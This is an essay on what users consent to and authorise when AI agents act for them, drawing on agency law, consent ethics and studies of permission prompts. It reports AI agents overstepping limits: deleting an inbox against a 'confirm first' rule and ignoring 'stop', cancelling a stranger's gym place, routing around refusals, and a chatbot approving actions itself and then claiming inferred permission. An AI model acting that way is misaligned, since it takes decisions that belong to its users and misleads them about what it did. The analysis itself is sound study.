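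So when Nadia has only given the instruction, she has consented to the goal but not to the full plan. After the explanation, her consent covers the plan and its ordinary steps, but not the risks and side effects that she neither heard about nor had reason to expect.

### General consent

Nadia could also have told her agent in advance that it may change any hotel booking as long as she can still cancel and pays no more than before. That would be general consent, which covers a class of acts without the person knowing about each one. Rida distinguishes four degrees of delegation, from lowest to highest. In the first, the agent fills the basket and the person confirms the purchase. In the second, it handles routine tasks, such as renewing a subscription, within limits like a spending cap. In the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs under a permission that other parties can verify. In the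 fourth, it runs a whole chain of actions, from comparing offers to forwarding the invoice. Rida thinks the limits should tighten as the agent's autonomy grows.

The case for general consent is that a user who had to approve every step would save little effort by delegating. General consent is also familiar from medical research. People who give blood or tissue to a biobank, which stores samples for researchers to use over many years, cannot know which studies will use theirs. *The Scope of Consent* argues that they can still permit those studies, since all consent is broad to some extent.

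The biobank case suggests a reply to the objection that a person cannot consent to what she cannot foresee. Donors don't know which studies will use their samples, but they know that the samples are for research, so they have not permitted anyone to sell their data or pass it to the police or an insurer. *The Scope of Consent* calls such permission "open-but-bounded" and compares it to a request for five red apples, which leaves open which apples but rules out green ones. Likewise, Nadia doesn't need to foresee the particular hotel if she can foresee the kind of change.

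The objection is stronger when the class has no clear boundary. "Do whatever it takes to get me a table" states a goal but sets no limit on the acts. Even a class that looks clear may include acts the user didn't expect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that gives its user's address to a restaurant, fails to get the booking, and tries another restaurant. The user expected one restaurant to have her address, and now two have it. She could have foreseen this if she had thought about how an agent handles failure, but few people would.

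General consent also weakens with time. If a woman says yes to a kiss but the man leaves and returns twenty years later, he cannot rely on her answer, though it is hard to say exactly when it expired. Similarly, a user with a well-paid job might let an agent spend up to €200 on travel. If she loses the job, that rule may no longer reflect what she wants, even if she never changed the setting.

General consent is real consent when the user can tell roughly which acts it covers. Limits on amounts, recipients and kinds of act make this easier to tell, but a statement of the goal alone usually doesn't.

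### Changing one's mind midway

A patient can withdraw consent she has already given. According to the Stanford entry, a substantial medical intervention is impermissible without her consent, even if she consented repeatedly before changing her mind. People who delegate to software need to be able to withdraw consent too. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines the right to let an automated agent use one's accounts as revocable, on the ground that delegation that can't be revoked starts to resemble handing over the account.

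In a task with several steps, withdrawing consent affects only the steps not yet taken. Suppose Nadia tells the agent to stop just after it has cancelled the guesthouse. The agent no longer has her consent to book the hotel, but if it simply stops, she has nowhere to sleep. It should stop, tell her that the guesthouse is cancelled and the hotel isn't booked, and ask whether she wants the old room back if it is still free. It would have been better to tell her at the start that it might not be able to get the room back after cancelling.

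Revoking consent may also not take full effect. Jenkins and colleagues describe a workflow in which one agent has passed part of the job to another. When the user revokes her consent, the second agent may carry on as if it were still in force, and other companies may already have stored her data. Sometimes the user has no proper way to revoke consent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents, and found that only six clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help a user who wants to stop a long task partway through.

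### What a user cannot agree to for others

Consent makes an exception to duties that others owe to the person who gives it. Parents can consent to treatment for their own young children, but not for other people's. Bird therefore had no right to give up the stranger's place in the gym queue. The Stanford entry gives a more serious example, the waiting list for donated organs. A patient who demands the next organ has no right to one meant for somebody ahead of him, even if his mind is perfectly clear.

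In the Lisbon case, Nadia can give up her own bed in the guesthouse, but she promised the other one to Tom. If she approves the exchange knowing this, she loses her complaint against the agent, while Tom keeps his complaint and can now direct it at her.

Some losses to third parties are not wrongs and do not need consent. If Nadia's agent books the last room in the hotel, other travellers lose the chance to stay there, but nobody owed it to them. Other cases are less clear. A user who lets an agent read her private messages also lets it read what her friends wrote to her, perhaps in confidence. She has every right to read their messages, but her friends may reasonably have assumed that only she would. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent, but they do not settle the question.

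A prior explanation to the user can still protect a third party indirectly. Tom's name may appear nowhere in the booking, so the agent has no reason to contact him. Nadia knows about him and could ask him, but only if she hears of the plan in time.

### What people approve when an agent asks

A prior explanation can do all this only if people read it and think about it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent that attempted 18 actions over a simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond the tasks, and included buying $12 travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

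Participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

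The people who wrote their own rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent for those who judged every action and 54 per cent for those with the model reviewer. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that judged every action remained statistically reliable. The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

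This group approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who judged every action. The reason is unclear, partly because they saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them. Yan also added some participants to this group later without random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result. The day was simulated, so nobody stood to lose money.

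These approvals may have been informed, since the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Someone who reads that the agent wants to buy $12 travel insurance and says yes has consented to it, whether or not the task required it. It is more worrying that people sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where such an action came back to them for a decision. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but participants who judged every action spent only about eight seconds on each, enough to read a sentence and little more. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects its user.

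Fatigue is easier to see among people who use agents at work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people are more likely to understate their carelessness than exaggerate it.

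Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. That figure alone does not show fatigue, because even an attentive user would approve nearly everything if the agent asked only for sensible things. In the survey, 77 per cent said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, so people do not stop paying attention altogether.

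One could argue that a tired click on a prompt counts as consent, because what matters is whether the person had a fair opportunity to choose. The Stanford entry raises this point about patients who neglect a simple explanation that they could have understood. The argument is good when there are ten readable prompts in a day, but much weaker when prompts come faster than anyone can read them. One of the interviewees said that there was "no way" to go through them all. Too many interruptions burden the user and also make the resulting consent worse.

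A tired user who clicks "approve" probably consents to something rather vague, like "another request of the usual kind". That is enough if the request is of the usual kind, but if it would delete a client's database, the click does not express a decision to delete anything. Software can only respond to what people click, not to what they have in mind, but a developer who knows that people stop reading after the fiftieth prompt cannot reasonably treat the fifty-first approval as a considered one. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn tool makers against taking repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

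Some users are never asked for consent. Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved an action itself without telling them, for example when it created a draft email. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The draft was harmless, but a user who has chosen that setting will naturally assume that nothing has happened if she hears nothing. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all. They could not see the internal workings of these products, and the details may be out of date because the products change quickly. Five of the 21 proposals predict the user's permissions from the context instead of relying on her explicit instructions. This may spare her many prompts,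 but predicting that she would agree is not the same as getting her consent.

Refusals can be as hard to interpret as approvals. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who denies access to a file of passwords may object only to opening that file, or may object to anything that requires a password, and a "deny" button does not show which. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent's permission to open files covered much more than the user had asked it to do.

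## What an instruction authorises

Human representatives also tend to have more access than permission. An employee with a key to the whole building may not be allowed into the director's office. The law of agency has dealt with such cases for centuries. It governs legal agents, who have the power to act for others, called principals. An AI agent is not a legal agent, because it is not a legal person. But its users face a problem that the legal rules address, which is that one party gives a short instruction and another has to work out what it covers.

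### Express and implied authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its Restatements summarise case law. They do not bind courts, but courts rely on them heavily.

Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". The belief must be reasonable, and it must rest on the principal's own words or conduct. A strong hunch about what would be good for the principal is not enough. The belief must also exist at the time of the act, so a principal's later delight does not show that the agent had authority all along. (Approval after the fact has rules of its own.)

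Actual authority can be express or implied. Express authority covers what the principal directly told the agent to do. Implied authority covers other acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (section 2.02). Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text that reprints the section, gives the example of a driver told to take a package across the country. She may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Similarly, a mechanic asked to repair the brakes doesn't need permission for each turn of the wrench, but he may not open a laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

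Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. You tell your representative to send a document overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The postal service costs $75 and a private courier $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, the representative can reasonably choose the courier, even though you never mentioned couriers. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

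In an example in section 2.02, a photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. The manager understands that she may not make other agreements for the photographer. One cheque has a line printed on the back saying that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. The manager has authority to deposit cheques but, by her own understanding, not to give up claims, even though one signature does both. An AI agent is often in much the same position when it ticks "I accept the terms" to complete a purchase. Accepting ordinary terms of sale is incidental to buying something, but ticking a box that also starts a yearly subscription is not.

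### Apparent authority

Actual authority concerns what passes between principal and agent, which outsiders usually can't see. Suppose a gallery owner introduces Marta to dealers as her buyer but privately tells her never to spend more than €5,000. Marta then agrees to pay €8,000 for a painting to a dealer who doesn't know about the limit. She had no actual authority to do this, but she had apparent authority, which under section 2.03 exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The owner must therefore honour the purchase, but she can claim the loss from Marta, because a legal agent who exceeds her authority is liable for it.

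The rule protects people who cannot check private instructions. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast those instructions, ending only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority. If a user has let her AI agent book rooms from her email address for a year and has always paid, a hotel has good reason to treat the next booking as hers, even if she told the agent yesterday to stop. A court might reach the same result without relying on agency law, by treating the message as the user's own.

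Apparent authority cannot come from the representative's claims alone. An AI agent that writes "my user has approved this" does not have apparent authority unless the user has done something to make the claim believable. Apparent authority also does not justify removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list, because the stranger had done nothing to suggest that somebody else's software could give up their place.

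### Why loyalty governs the reading

Instructions are often ambiguous, and section 2.02 sets an order of priority for interpreting them. If the agent knows what the principal means, the agent must follow that meaning, however odd the words. If a man calls his newer car "the old one" because it keeps breaking down, an assistant who knows this and is told to sell "the old one" must sell the newer car. If the agent knows of no special meaning, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, including the agent's fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

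In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the legal scholar Deborah DeMott treats loyalty as the benchmark for how an agent should interpret instructions and act on them. She connects loyalty with the principal's control. She describes a legal agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute who takes over. The principal can give new instructions at any time, even if a contract between them forbids it. This power would be of little use if the agent could choose whichever reading of an instruction suited him.

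Loyalty in this sense rules out some readings that the words of an instruction allow. Suppose you ask an assistant to buy a good laptop for under €1,000, and he buys one for €990 from his brother's shop when the same model costs €900 next door. He has followed the instruction literally, but he could not reasonably believe you wanted this.

An agent also cannot reinterpret an instruction to fit what he thinks is good for the principal. A legal agent who thinks the principal is making a mistake can say so, but section 8.09 requires him to comply with lawful instructions. A travel agent whose client tells him to book a cheap flight with two changes cannot read this as "book whatever flight is best for her", even if he is sure she will regret the changes.

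An official comment on section 1.01, which the course provider Sophia quotes, tells agents to further purposes they know or should know the principal has. People have several purposes at once, so an action is not authorised just because it serves one of them. Someone who wants a place in a class usually also wants to stay on good terms with the gym, and a representative who serves the first aim at the expense of the second has misunderstood the instruction.

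### The duty to inform, and when it comes first

A legal agent must also make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties, including facts about the agent's own conduct. DeMott gives the example of a lawsuit over Yahoo in which a court held that the chief executive may have breached this duty by withholding information from the board about changes to her second-in-command's pay package. An agent need not disclose information she has a duty to someone else to keep secret, and principals can say that they do not want to hear about certain things.

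Several of these rules together sometimes require an agent to speak to the principal before acting, but they do not create a general duty to explain first. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of its acts, and a prompt report afterwards will often satisfy that.

In the simplest case, an instruction has two plausible readings that lead to very different results. An agent who guesses which one was meant may act without authority, but can avoid this by asking first.

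An agent must also check with the principal before acting when circumstances have changed. Under section 3.09, authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer assent. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Someone who sends an agent out for eggs has probably not thought about such a price, but it is fairly obvious that they would object to it, so the agent should come back and ask.

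An agent must explain most when it has a conflict of interest. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as buying from the agent's own company. The consent is valid only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed all the material facts that it knows or should know, unless the principal already knows them or does not want to know them. The consent must also concern either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. General consent is therefore more limited here, and a clause that lets the agent "act in its own interest where appropriate" would not be enough.

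The excerpts contain no separate rule for acts that cannot be undone, but the purpose of the duty to inform suggests one. DeMott explains that information helps the principal to exercise control, and a report made after an irreversible act comes too late for that. The case for telling her later is therefore weaker the harder the act is to reverse and the more likely she is to object.

### Three ways of asking for a place

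Suppose a user is fourth on the waiting list for an exercise class, and his AI agent finds that it can cancel other people's places. What he has authorised depends on what he said, just as it would if he had sent a friend to the front desk and the friend could cross names off the list.

If the user said "book me a class", he expressly authorised a booking. He also authorised what normally goes with one, such as logging in, reading the timetable and probably joining a waiting list. He did not authorise the agent to cancel a stranger's place, because that is neither necessary nor incidental to booking a class. A reasonable friend sent on the same errand would not think it included crossing out someone's name, and would report back if the class was full.

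"Can you move me up the list?" is harder to interpret. Under section 3.01, the principal creates actual authority by expressing assent that the agent take action. Someone who asks whether something is possible may not have decided whether they want it. But people often use questions as requests. If you ask a dry cleaner "Can you get this stain out?", he may take the jacket and start. If you ask a builder "Can you take out this wall?", he should not start, because you need to know what it would cost and whether the ceiling would stay up before you can decide, and the work is hard to undo.

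The question about the waiting list is like the one about the wall. An honest answer would have been "only by cancelling somebody else's place", and most users would want to hear that before saying yes. If the agent knows that the user often phrases instructions as questions, it can take the words as a request. Even then, the request covers only the ordinary ways of moving up, such as asking the gym or watching for a free place, and not taking someone else's. So although the order of events in the reported gym case is disputed, the user had not authorised the cancellation, whether or not he had already asked about the list.

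"Move me up the list whatever it takes" is a broad instruction. It allows more persistence and perhaps more expense, so the agent could check for openings every five minutes, or pay a small fee for priority if the gym offers one. But people seldom mean "whatever it takes" literally. A buyer who says it to her estate agent expects a high bid, and she would be appalled if he threatened the other bidders. Without more context, a reasonable AI agent would not take the phrase to include removing a stranger from the list. If the agent thinks the user might mean that, it should ask.

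Context could change this. Suppose the agent has explained that it can move the user up only by cancelling someone else's place, and he replies "do whatever it takes". He has then authorised the cancellation, in the sense that he cannot complain that the agent exceeded its instructions. He may also have to pay damages. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), a principal is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or trespass) that the agent commits with actual authority, as when someone hires another person to start a fight. But his authorisation does not make the cancellation permissible, because the place was not his to give up. A legal agent's duty to obey also covers only lawful instructions.

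### Access without authority

None of these answers depends on whether the cancel command works, because an AI can have access to something without having authority to use it. Access can be evidence of authority, since a user who connects a payment card presumably expects some payments. But a flaw in somebody else's booking system is not evidence that the user authorised the AI to use it, because the user did not create the flaw and may not know of it.

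An agent's access can also grow without any new decision by the user. Yan explains that agents can discover new tools from many services while they run, and that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match its full effects. A user who connected an agent to a calendar service in March may find in June that the agent can also delete shared calendars. She has given no new instructions since March, so the agent's authority has not changed.

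The opposite problem arises when a user sets a clear limit that nothing in the software enforces. Yan opens with a 2026 case in which an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it did not stop when she told it to.

The question of authority is much easier here than in the waiting list case. Confirmation was an express condition, and deleting a message is an action on any ordinary reading of the word. Implied authority only fills gaps that a principal has left, and she had left none here, so it does not help to argue that deletion is incidental to tidying an inbox. When she told the agent to stop, she also revoked whatever authority remained. Under section 3.10, a revocation takes effect when the other party has notice of it, so a human assistant who heard "stop" and carried on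 would have no defence.

What counts as notice to software is less clear. A message may reach the program while the model is partway through a long series of steps, and the model may not process it until those steps are over. The delay doesn't change what the user permitted, but it matters to developers because a stop command is useless if it is processed only after the deletions. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If a condition matters, the software around the model should block the action until the user confirms it.

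### Implied authority and value alignment

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they give an AI system an objective. The objective is always incomplete, because nobody can list everything the system should avoid while pursuing it. Riedl and Desai, both of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compare implied authority with value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Both fill in what an instruction leaves out.

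A human agent interprets an instruction by working out what a reasonable person would infer from it, knowing that the law may hold him liable for a mistake. A language model relies on alignment training. Developers first train it on examples of preferred responses. Then a second system scores its outputs, and further training makes the low-scoring kinds less likely. Riedl and Desai report that developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

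Comparing implied authority with alignment training is useful, but the two differ in whose wishes settle what an instruction leaves open. Implied authority depends on what the particular principal wants, as far as the agent can tell. Alignment training mostly instils general habits that a developer chose for millions of users. These habits will often match what a particular user wants, but an agent that is well aligned in general may still misread a user with unusual preferences.

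Riedl and Desai also find a gap in loyalty. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful, and she paid less than her limit, so she may never suspect anything. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Companies can easily create such a preference by adding instructions that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models ranked instructions from the platform and from developers above those of users. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to the user within the law, and to tell third parties who they are acting for.

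They worried less about accidents. In 2025 they thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal would find and carry out a plan that overtly harms someone. They also expected the checks built into online commerce to catch many mistakes, because sellers verify identity and payment, and banks can reverse a charge. The incidents of 2026 make this look too optimistic. The gym's booking software was supposed to be such a check, but it had a flaw. Reversing a charge recovers only money, so it would not have restored the researcher's email or the stranger's place in the queue.

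### Whether the analogy misleads

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to apply agency law to AI agents at all. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that an AI system cannot make agreements, hold property or lose a licence. Programming it to behave dutifully does not give it a legal duty. The American Law Institute's definition of agency supports this, since section 1.01 describes a relationship between two persons who both agree to it.

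The paper's second argument would hold even if the law recognised AI systems as persons. Agency law was designed for people, who are tempted to put themselves first and can be deterred by the threat of liability. A language model has no savings or reputation to lose. Its behaviour depends on the company that trained it, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the application, and the user, so it can't give any one of them undivided loyalty. Complete loyalty to the user would also be undesirable, because an agent that obeyed its user in everything would help with fraud.

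A user who hears that the program is her "agent" may trust it too much. She may assume that it is bound to put her first and that somebody will compensate her if it doesn't, but the provider's terms of service may limit both the duty and the compensation. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that if anyone is the legal agent, it must be the company that provides the service, with full responsibility for what its software does.

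That proposal suits a company that offers to represent people, such as the paper's imaginary literary agency, which uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. It does not suit a person who installs an open-source agent on his own computer, because no company has agreed to act for him. The point about terms of service also needs qualification. DeMott reports that a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties does not remove them if the agreement has the essential structure of an agency relationship, but that the parties can narrow what the relationship covers. Auction houses, for example, reserve the right to consult experts even if the seller objects. A carefully drafted agreement may therefore achieve much of what a disclaimer would have.

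Riedl and Desai accept that a software agent is not the same as a human one and that the law cannot punish it, but they reply that agency law can still guide design and perhaps inform how courts think about liability. This seems right about the rules for reading instructions. What "move me up the list" authorised is a question about a person's words, even if the agent that received them is not a person. We also don't need to settle whether an AI agent has beliefs, because we can ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information it had. A developer can test an agent against that standard before releasing it.

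The reply is much weaker for the rules about loyalty and compensation, which work by making someone pay. A developer can train a model to prefer the $425 offer, but if it picks the other one, the user cannot sue the model for the $25.

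## Whether it is enough that the person would have agreed

Sometimes an AI agent does something that nothing its user said covers. Someone defending the agent may admit this but argue that she would have said yes if it had asked. The rules for reading instructions can't settle whether this defence works, because the defender isn't claiming that she gave permission. In some cases the defence looks good. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious, and a blood transfusion will save her life. Doctors normally need consent, and she cannot give it. Almost everyone thinks they should go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have consented if she had been awake. The philosopher David Enoch begins with this patient in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), and argues that hypothetical consent sometimes matters but cannot do everything actual consent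 does.

### Tacit, apparent and hypothetical consent

Courts often use "implied consent" for several different things. The law professor Kenneth Simons tries to separate them in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. One is tacit consent. For example, the chair of a board announces that it will meet again next Thursday unless anyone objects, and nobody does. The members have actually consented, because they heard the announcement and could have objected.

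Apparent consent is a reasonable but mistaken belief that someone has consented. In an example that Simons bases on an American case of 1891, a passenger leaving a ship tells a friend that she doesn't want to be vaccinated. She then stands in the queue and holds out her arm, and the ship's nurse vaccinates her. She has not consented, but the nurse reasonably believes she has, so the nurse is not liable.

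Hypothetical consent, which Simons also calls presumed consent, involves no such mistake. Two acquaintances are camping, and one falls asleep by the fire and starts to shiver. The other puts a sleeping bag over her. He knows she hasn't agreed, but he has no reason to think she would mind.

The three are easy to confuse when explaining what an AI agent did. "She approved it" is a claim about the past, and we can check it against her messages. The chatbot made this kind of claim when it told Michael and Roesner that it had inferred permission from their request. "She would have approved it" is about a conversation that never took place, so no message can confirm it. Her silence doesn't confirm it either, unless she saw the proposal and had time to object. If the agent posts a notice in a folder she never opens, she has not tacitly consented.

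### Two reasons to dismiss it

The first objection is that consent is a power, and a power has an effect only when someone uses it. If a woman hasn't said you may use her car, it is hard to see why it should matter that she would have. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty man that there would have been water under other conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) made the same point about political theories that rest on a contract people would have signed. He said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

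The second objection is that hypothetical consent is idle even when it is present. The unconscious patient would have agreed for some reason, perhaps because she wants to go on living and finish what she has started. That already seems to be a good reason to give her the blood. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it goes:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
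2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

If the argument succeeds, "you would have said yes" is a roundabout way of saying that there were good reasons for the act. The defender might as well give those reasons, which the user can then dispute. Hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Someone who asks what Jesus would do can treat the answer as a good sign of what is right without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Enoch thinks that in cases like the patient's we want more than evidence.

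### Why the argument fails

Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps, but he denies that the fifth follows. He compares the argument with one about chemistry. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process needs only a soluble substance, the best explanation of the process is that the substance is soluble, whichever structure makes it so. Nobody would conclude from solubility's physical basis that it plays no part in the explanation.

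A patient might have agreed to treatment because she was afraid of death, because she does whatever doctors tell her, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. If the doctor may treat her whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then the treatment is permissible because she would have agreed.

David Estlund reaches the same result more quickly in *Normative Consent and Authority*. Even if hypothetical consent rests on something else, other things may still rest on hypothetical consent. If one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third, the third one's fall traces back to the first, but the second still knocked it over.

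This reply only removes an obstacle. Whether hypothetical consent matters in a given case depends on the conditions we imagine. Enoch finds "if she had been awake" and "if he had known about the bridge" promising, because in those cases we don't care why the person would have agreed. "If he had been rational" is less promising, because it already includes our view of which reasons are good.

Estlund draws a related distinction between two kinds of hypothetical consent. One is based on the attitudes of a particular person. Suppose a man who both sings and plays the saxophone has a spreading disease and cannot be consulted. Surgeons can remove the fingers of his left hand, which will end his career as a saxophonist, or leave the disease to spread until he cannot sing. We want to know what he was close to choosing, which may differ from what is best for him. The other kind is based on a standard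 of what anyone would agree to if they were rational or moral.

Defences of AI agents often move from what a reasonable user would want to what a particular user would have agreed to. "Any reasonable user would want automatic renewal" appeals to a general standard, and is little evidence of what a woman who lets her subscriptions lapse on purpose would have accepted. A developer who claims that she would have agreed needs evidence from her.

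### The believer and the man afraid of needles

Enoch makes his positive case for hypothetical consent by comparing patients. Imagine two more who arrive unconscious and need blood. The first is a Christian Scientist who, in the example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. The second has no such beliefs but is terrified of needles. Both would have refused if they had been awake.

Enoch thinks treating the man who is afraid of needles is permissible. He isn't sure whether treating the Christian Scientist is, but he is sure it is more problematic. Both would have said no if awake, and we can stipulate that both would have accepted the blood if rational, so neither hypothetical explains the difference.

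He attributes this to a difference in depth between the two refusals. The believer wants to refuse blood and to be someone who refuses it. Her faith is part of how she understands herself. The anxious man has a fear he would gladly lose. Giving him blood frustrates a desire he doesn't identify with, while giving it to her violates a commitment close to the centre of her life. So the hypothetical conditions that matter are those that reveal a person's deep commitments and filter out desires they feel alienated from.

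One could object that only the commitments matter now, and that consent is again irrelevant. Enoch's answer is partly that the two are nearly the same thing. But he also considers a weak-willed believer who would have begged for the blood if he had been awake and facing death. The believer's commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch admits he doesn't know what to do in this case, and suggests that both matter.

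The weak-willed believer is an unusual patient, but many users of AI agents are like him in smaller ways. Suppose a woman has resolved to stop buying clothes late at night, but her purchase history shows that she accepts nearly every offer she sees after eleven. A model trained on that history will predict that she would say yes to a coat at midnight, and it may well be right. Buying the coat would still go against something she cares about more. Click records are good evidence of what people would click, but poorer evidence of their commitments.

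Simons raises the opposite objection to Enoch. He sees some force in the distinction between the patients but doubts that it is enough to make one transfusion permissible and the other not. He is firmer about the law, which he thinks should not recognise the distinction where there is adequate proof that each patient would refuse blood in all circumstances. If a hospital knows that the anxious man has signed a form refusing transfusions, it should respect the form even though he refused out of a fear of needles.

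This seems right for AI agents too. Suppose a user who is nervous about flying has told his agent never to book a flight. The agent may have evidence that he is ashamed of the fear and wishes he could overcome it. It still shouldn't book one, because he has actually refused, and an agent that decides which of its user's refusals are deep and which are superficial is making a decision that belongs to him. Considering how deeply he holds a preference is more useful when he has said nothing and the agent must guess.

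### The salt at the dinner table

The idea of depth explains one reason why consent matters, and Enoch illustrates a second with an example from his own dinner table. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, because it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake. She denies him the final say on a matter that is his to decide.

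Enoch calls the first value non-alienation and this second one sovereignty. His later article *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) defines both as forms of autonomy. You have autonomy as non-alienation over a matter to the extent that your own values or deep commitments determine it, and autonomy as sovereignty if the choice is yours to make. The two usually go together, but not always. For example, someone who hides a weak-willed man's cigarettes may bring his life closer to his own commitments while taking a decision away from him.

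If the concern is non-alienation, that a person should not have to live against her own commitments, then treating her as she would have wanted can sometimes meet it as well as her actual consent would. But if the concern is that she should have the last word, then what she actually said matters, and a guess about what she would have said is no substitute. On this second concern, Enoch agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent is no consent at all. He thinks this is why no claim about what a person would have agreed to can excuse having sex with her after she said no, and why a dictator whose policies match everyone's deepest values is still a dictator.

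The line between the two values is not always clear. If a composer makes an obvious slip in a score, correcting it may respect her sovereignty, because the corrected note is the one she meant to write. Fixing a typo in a user's letter is much the same. But if the composer insists that the note is correct, changing it does not respect her sovereignty.

A low-stakes example, which Enoch credits to an unpublished paper by Japa Pallikkathayil, illustrates the point. Your colleague is away from his office and you want to borrow a book from his shelf. He would gladly say yes if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking.

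His attitude is consistent, because "Would he lend me the book if I asked?" and "Would he want me to take it without asking?" are different questions. Only the second describes what you are about to do. The first assumes that you ask, which is the very thing he cares about. Enoch suggests that in such cases we should imagine an ideal adviser who wants what is best for the colleague as he actually is, and ask what that adviser would recommend. Presumably the adviser would tell you to send the colleague a message.

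A defender of the argument can reply that the user would also have agreed not to be asked. Many people would, at least about small things, and where that is true the colleague's kind of complaint no longer applies. But this is another prediction about a question nobody asked the user. Relying on it is odd when she is available, since she could answer once for a whole class of acts. If she says yes, the agent has her general consent and no longer needs the argument.

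### Users who can and cannot be reached

Suppose Nadia is on her flight to Lisbon, without internet access, when her guesthouse writes that a pipe has burst. The guesthouse can move her booking to another house on the same street, at the same price, if someone accepts within the hour. Her AI agent accepts. She has little reason to complain about this, because the evidence that she would agree is very strong, nobody can ask her in time, and waiting could leave her without a bed.

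Now suppose the same message arrives while Nadia is at her desk with her phone beside her, and the agent accepts without asking. The offer, the evidence and the prediction are the same, but this time she could have made the final decision herself by reading one message. The agent's accuracy does not explain why it didn't let her.

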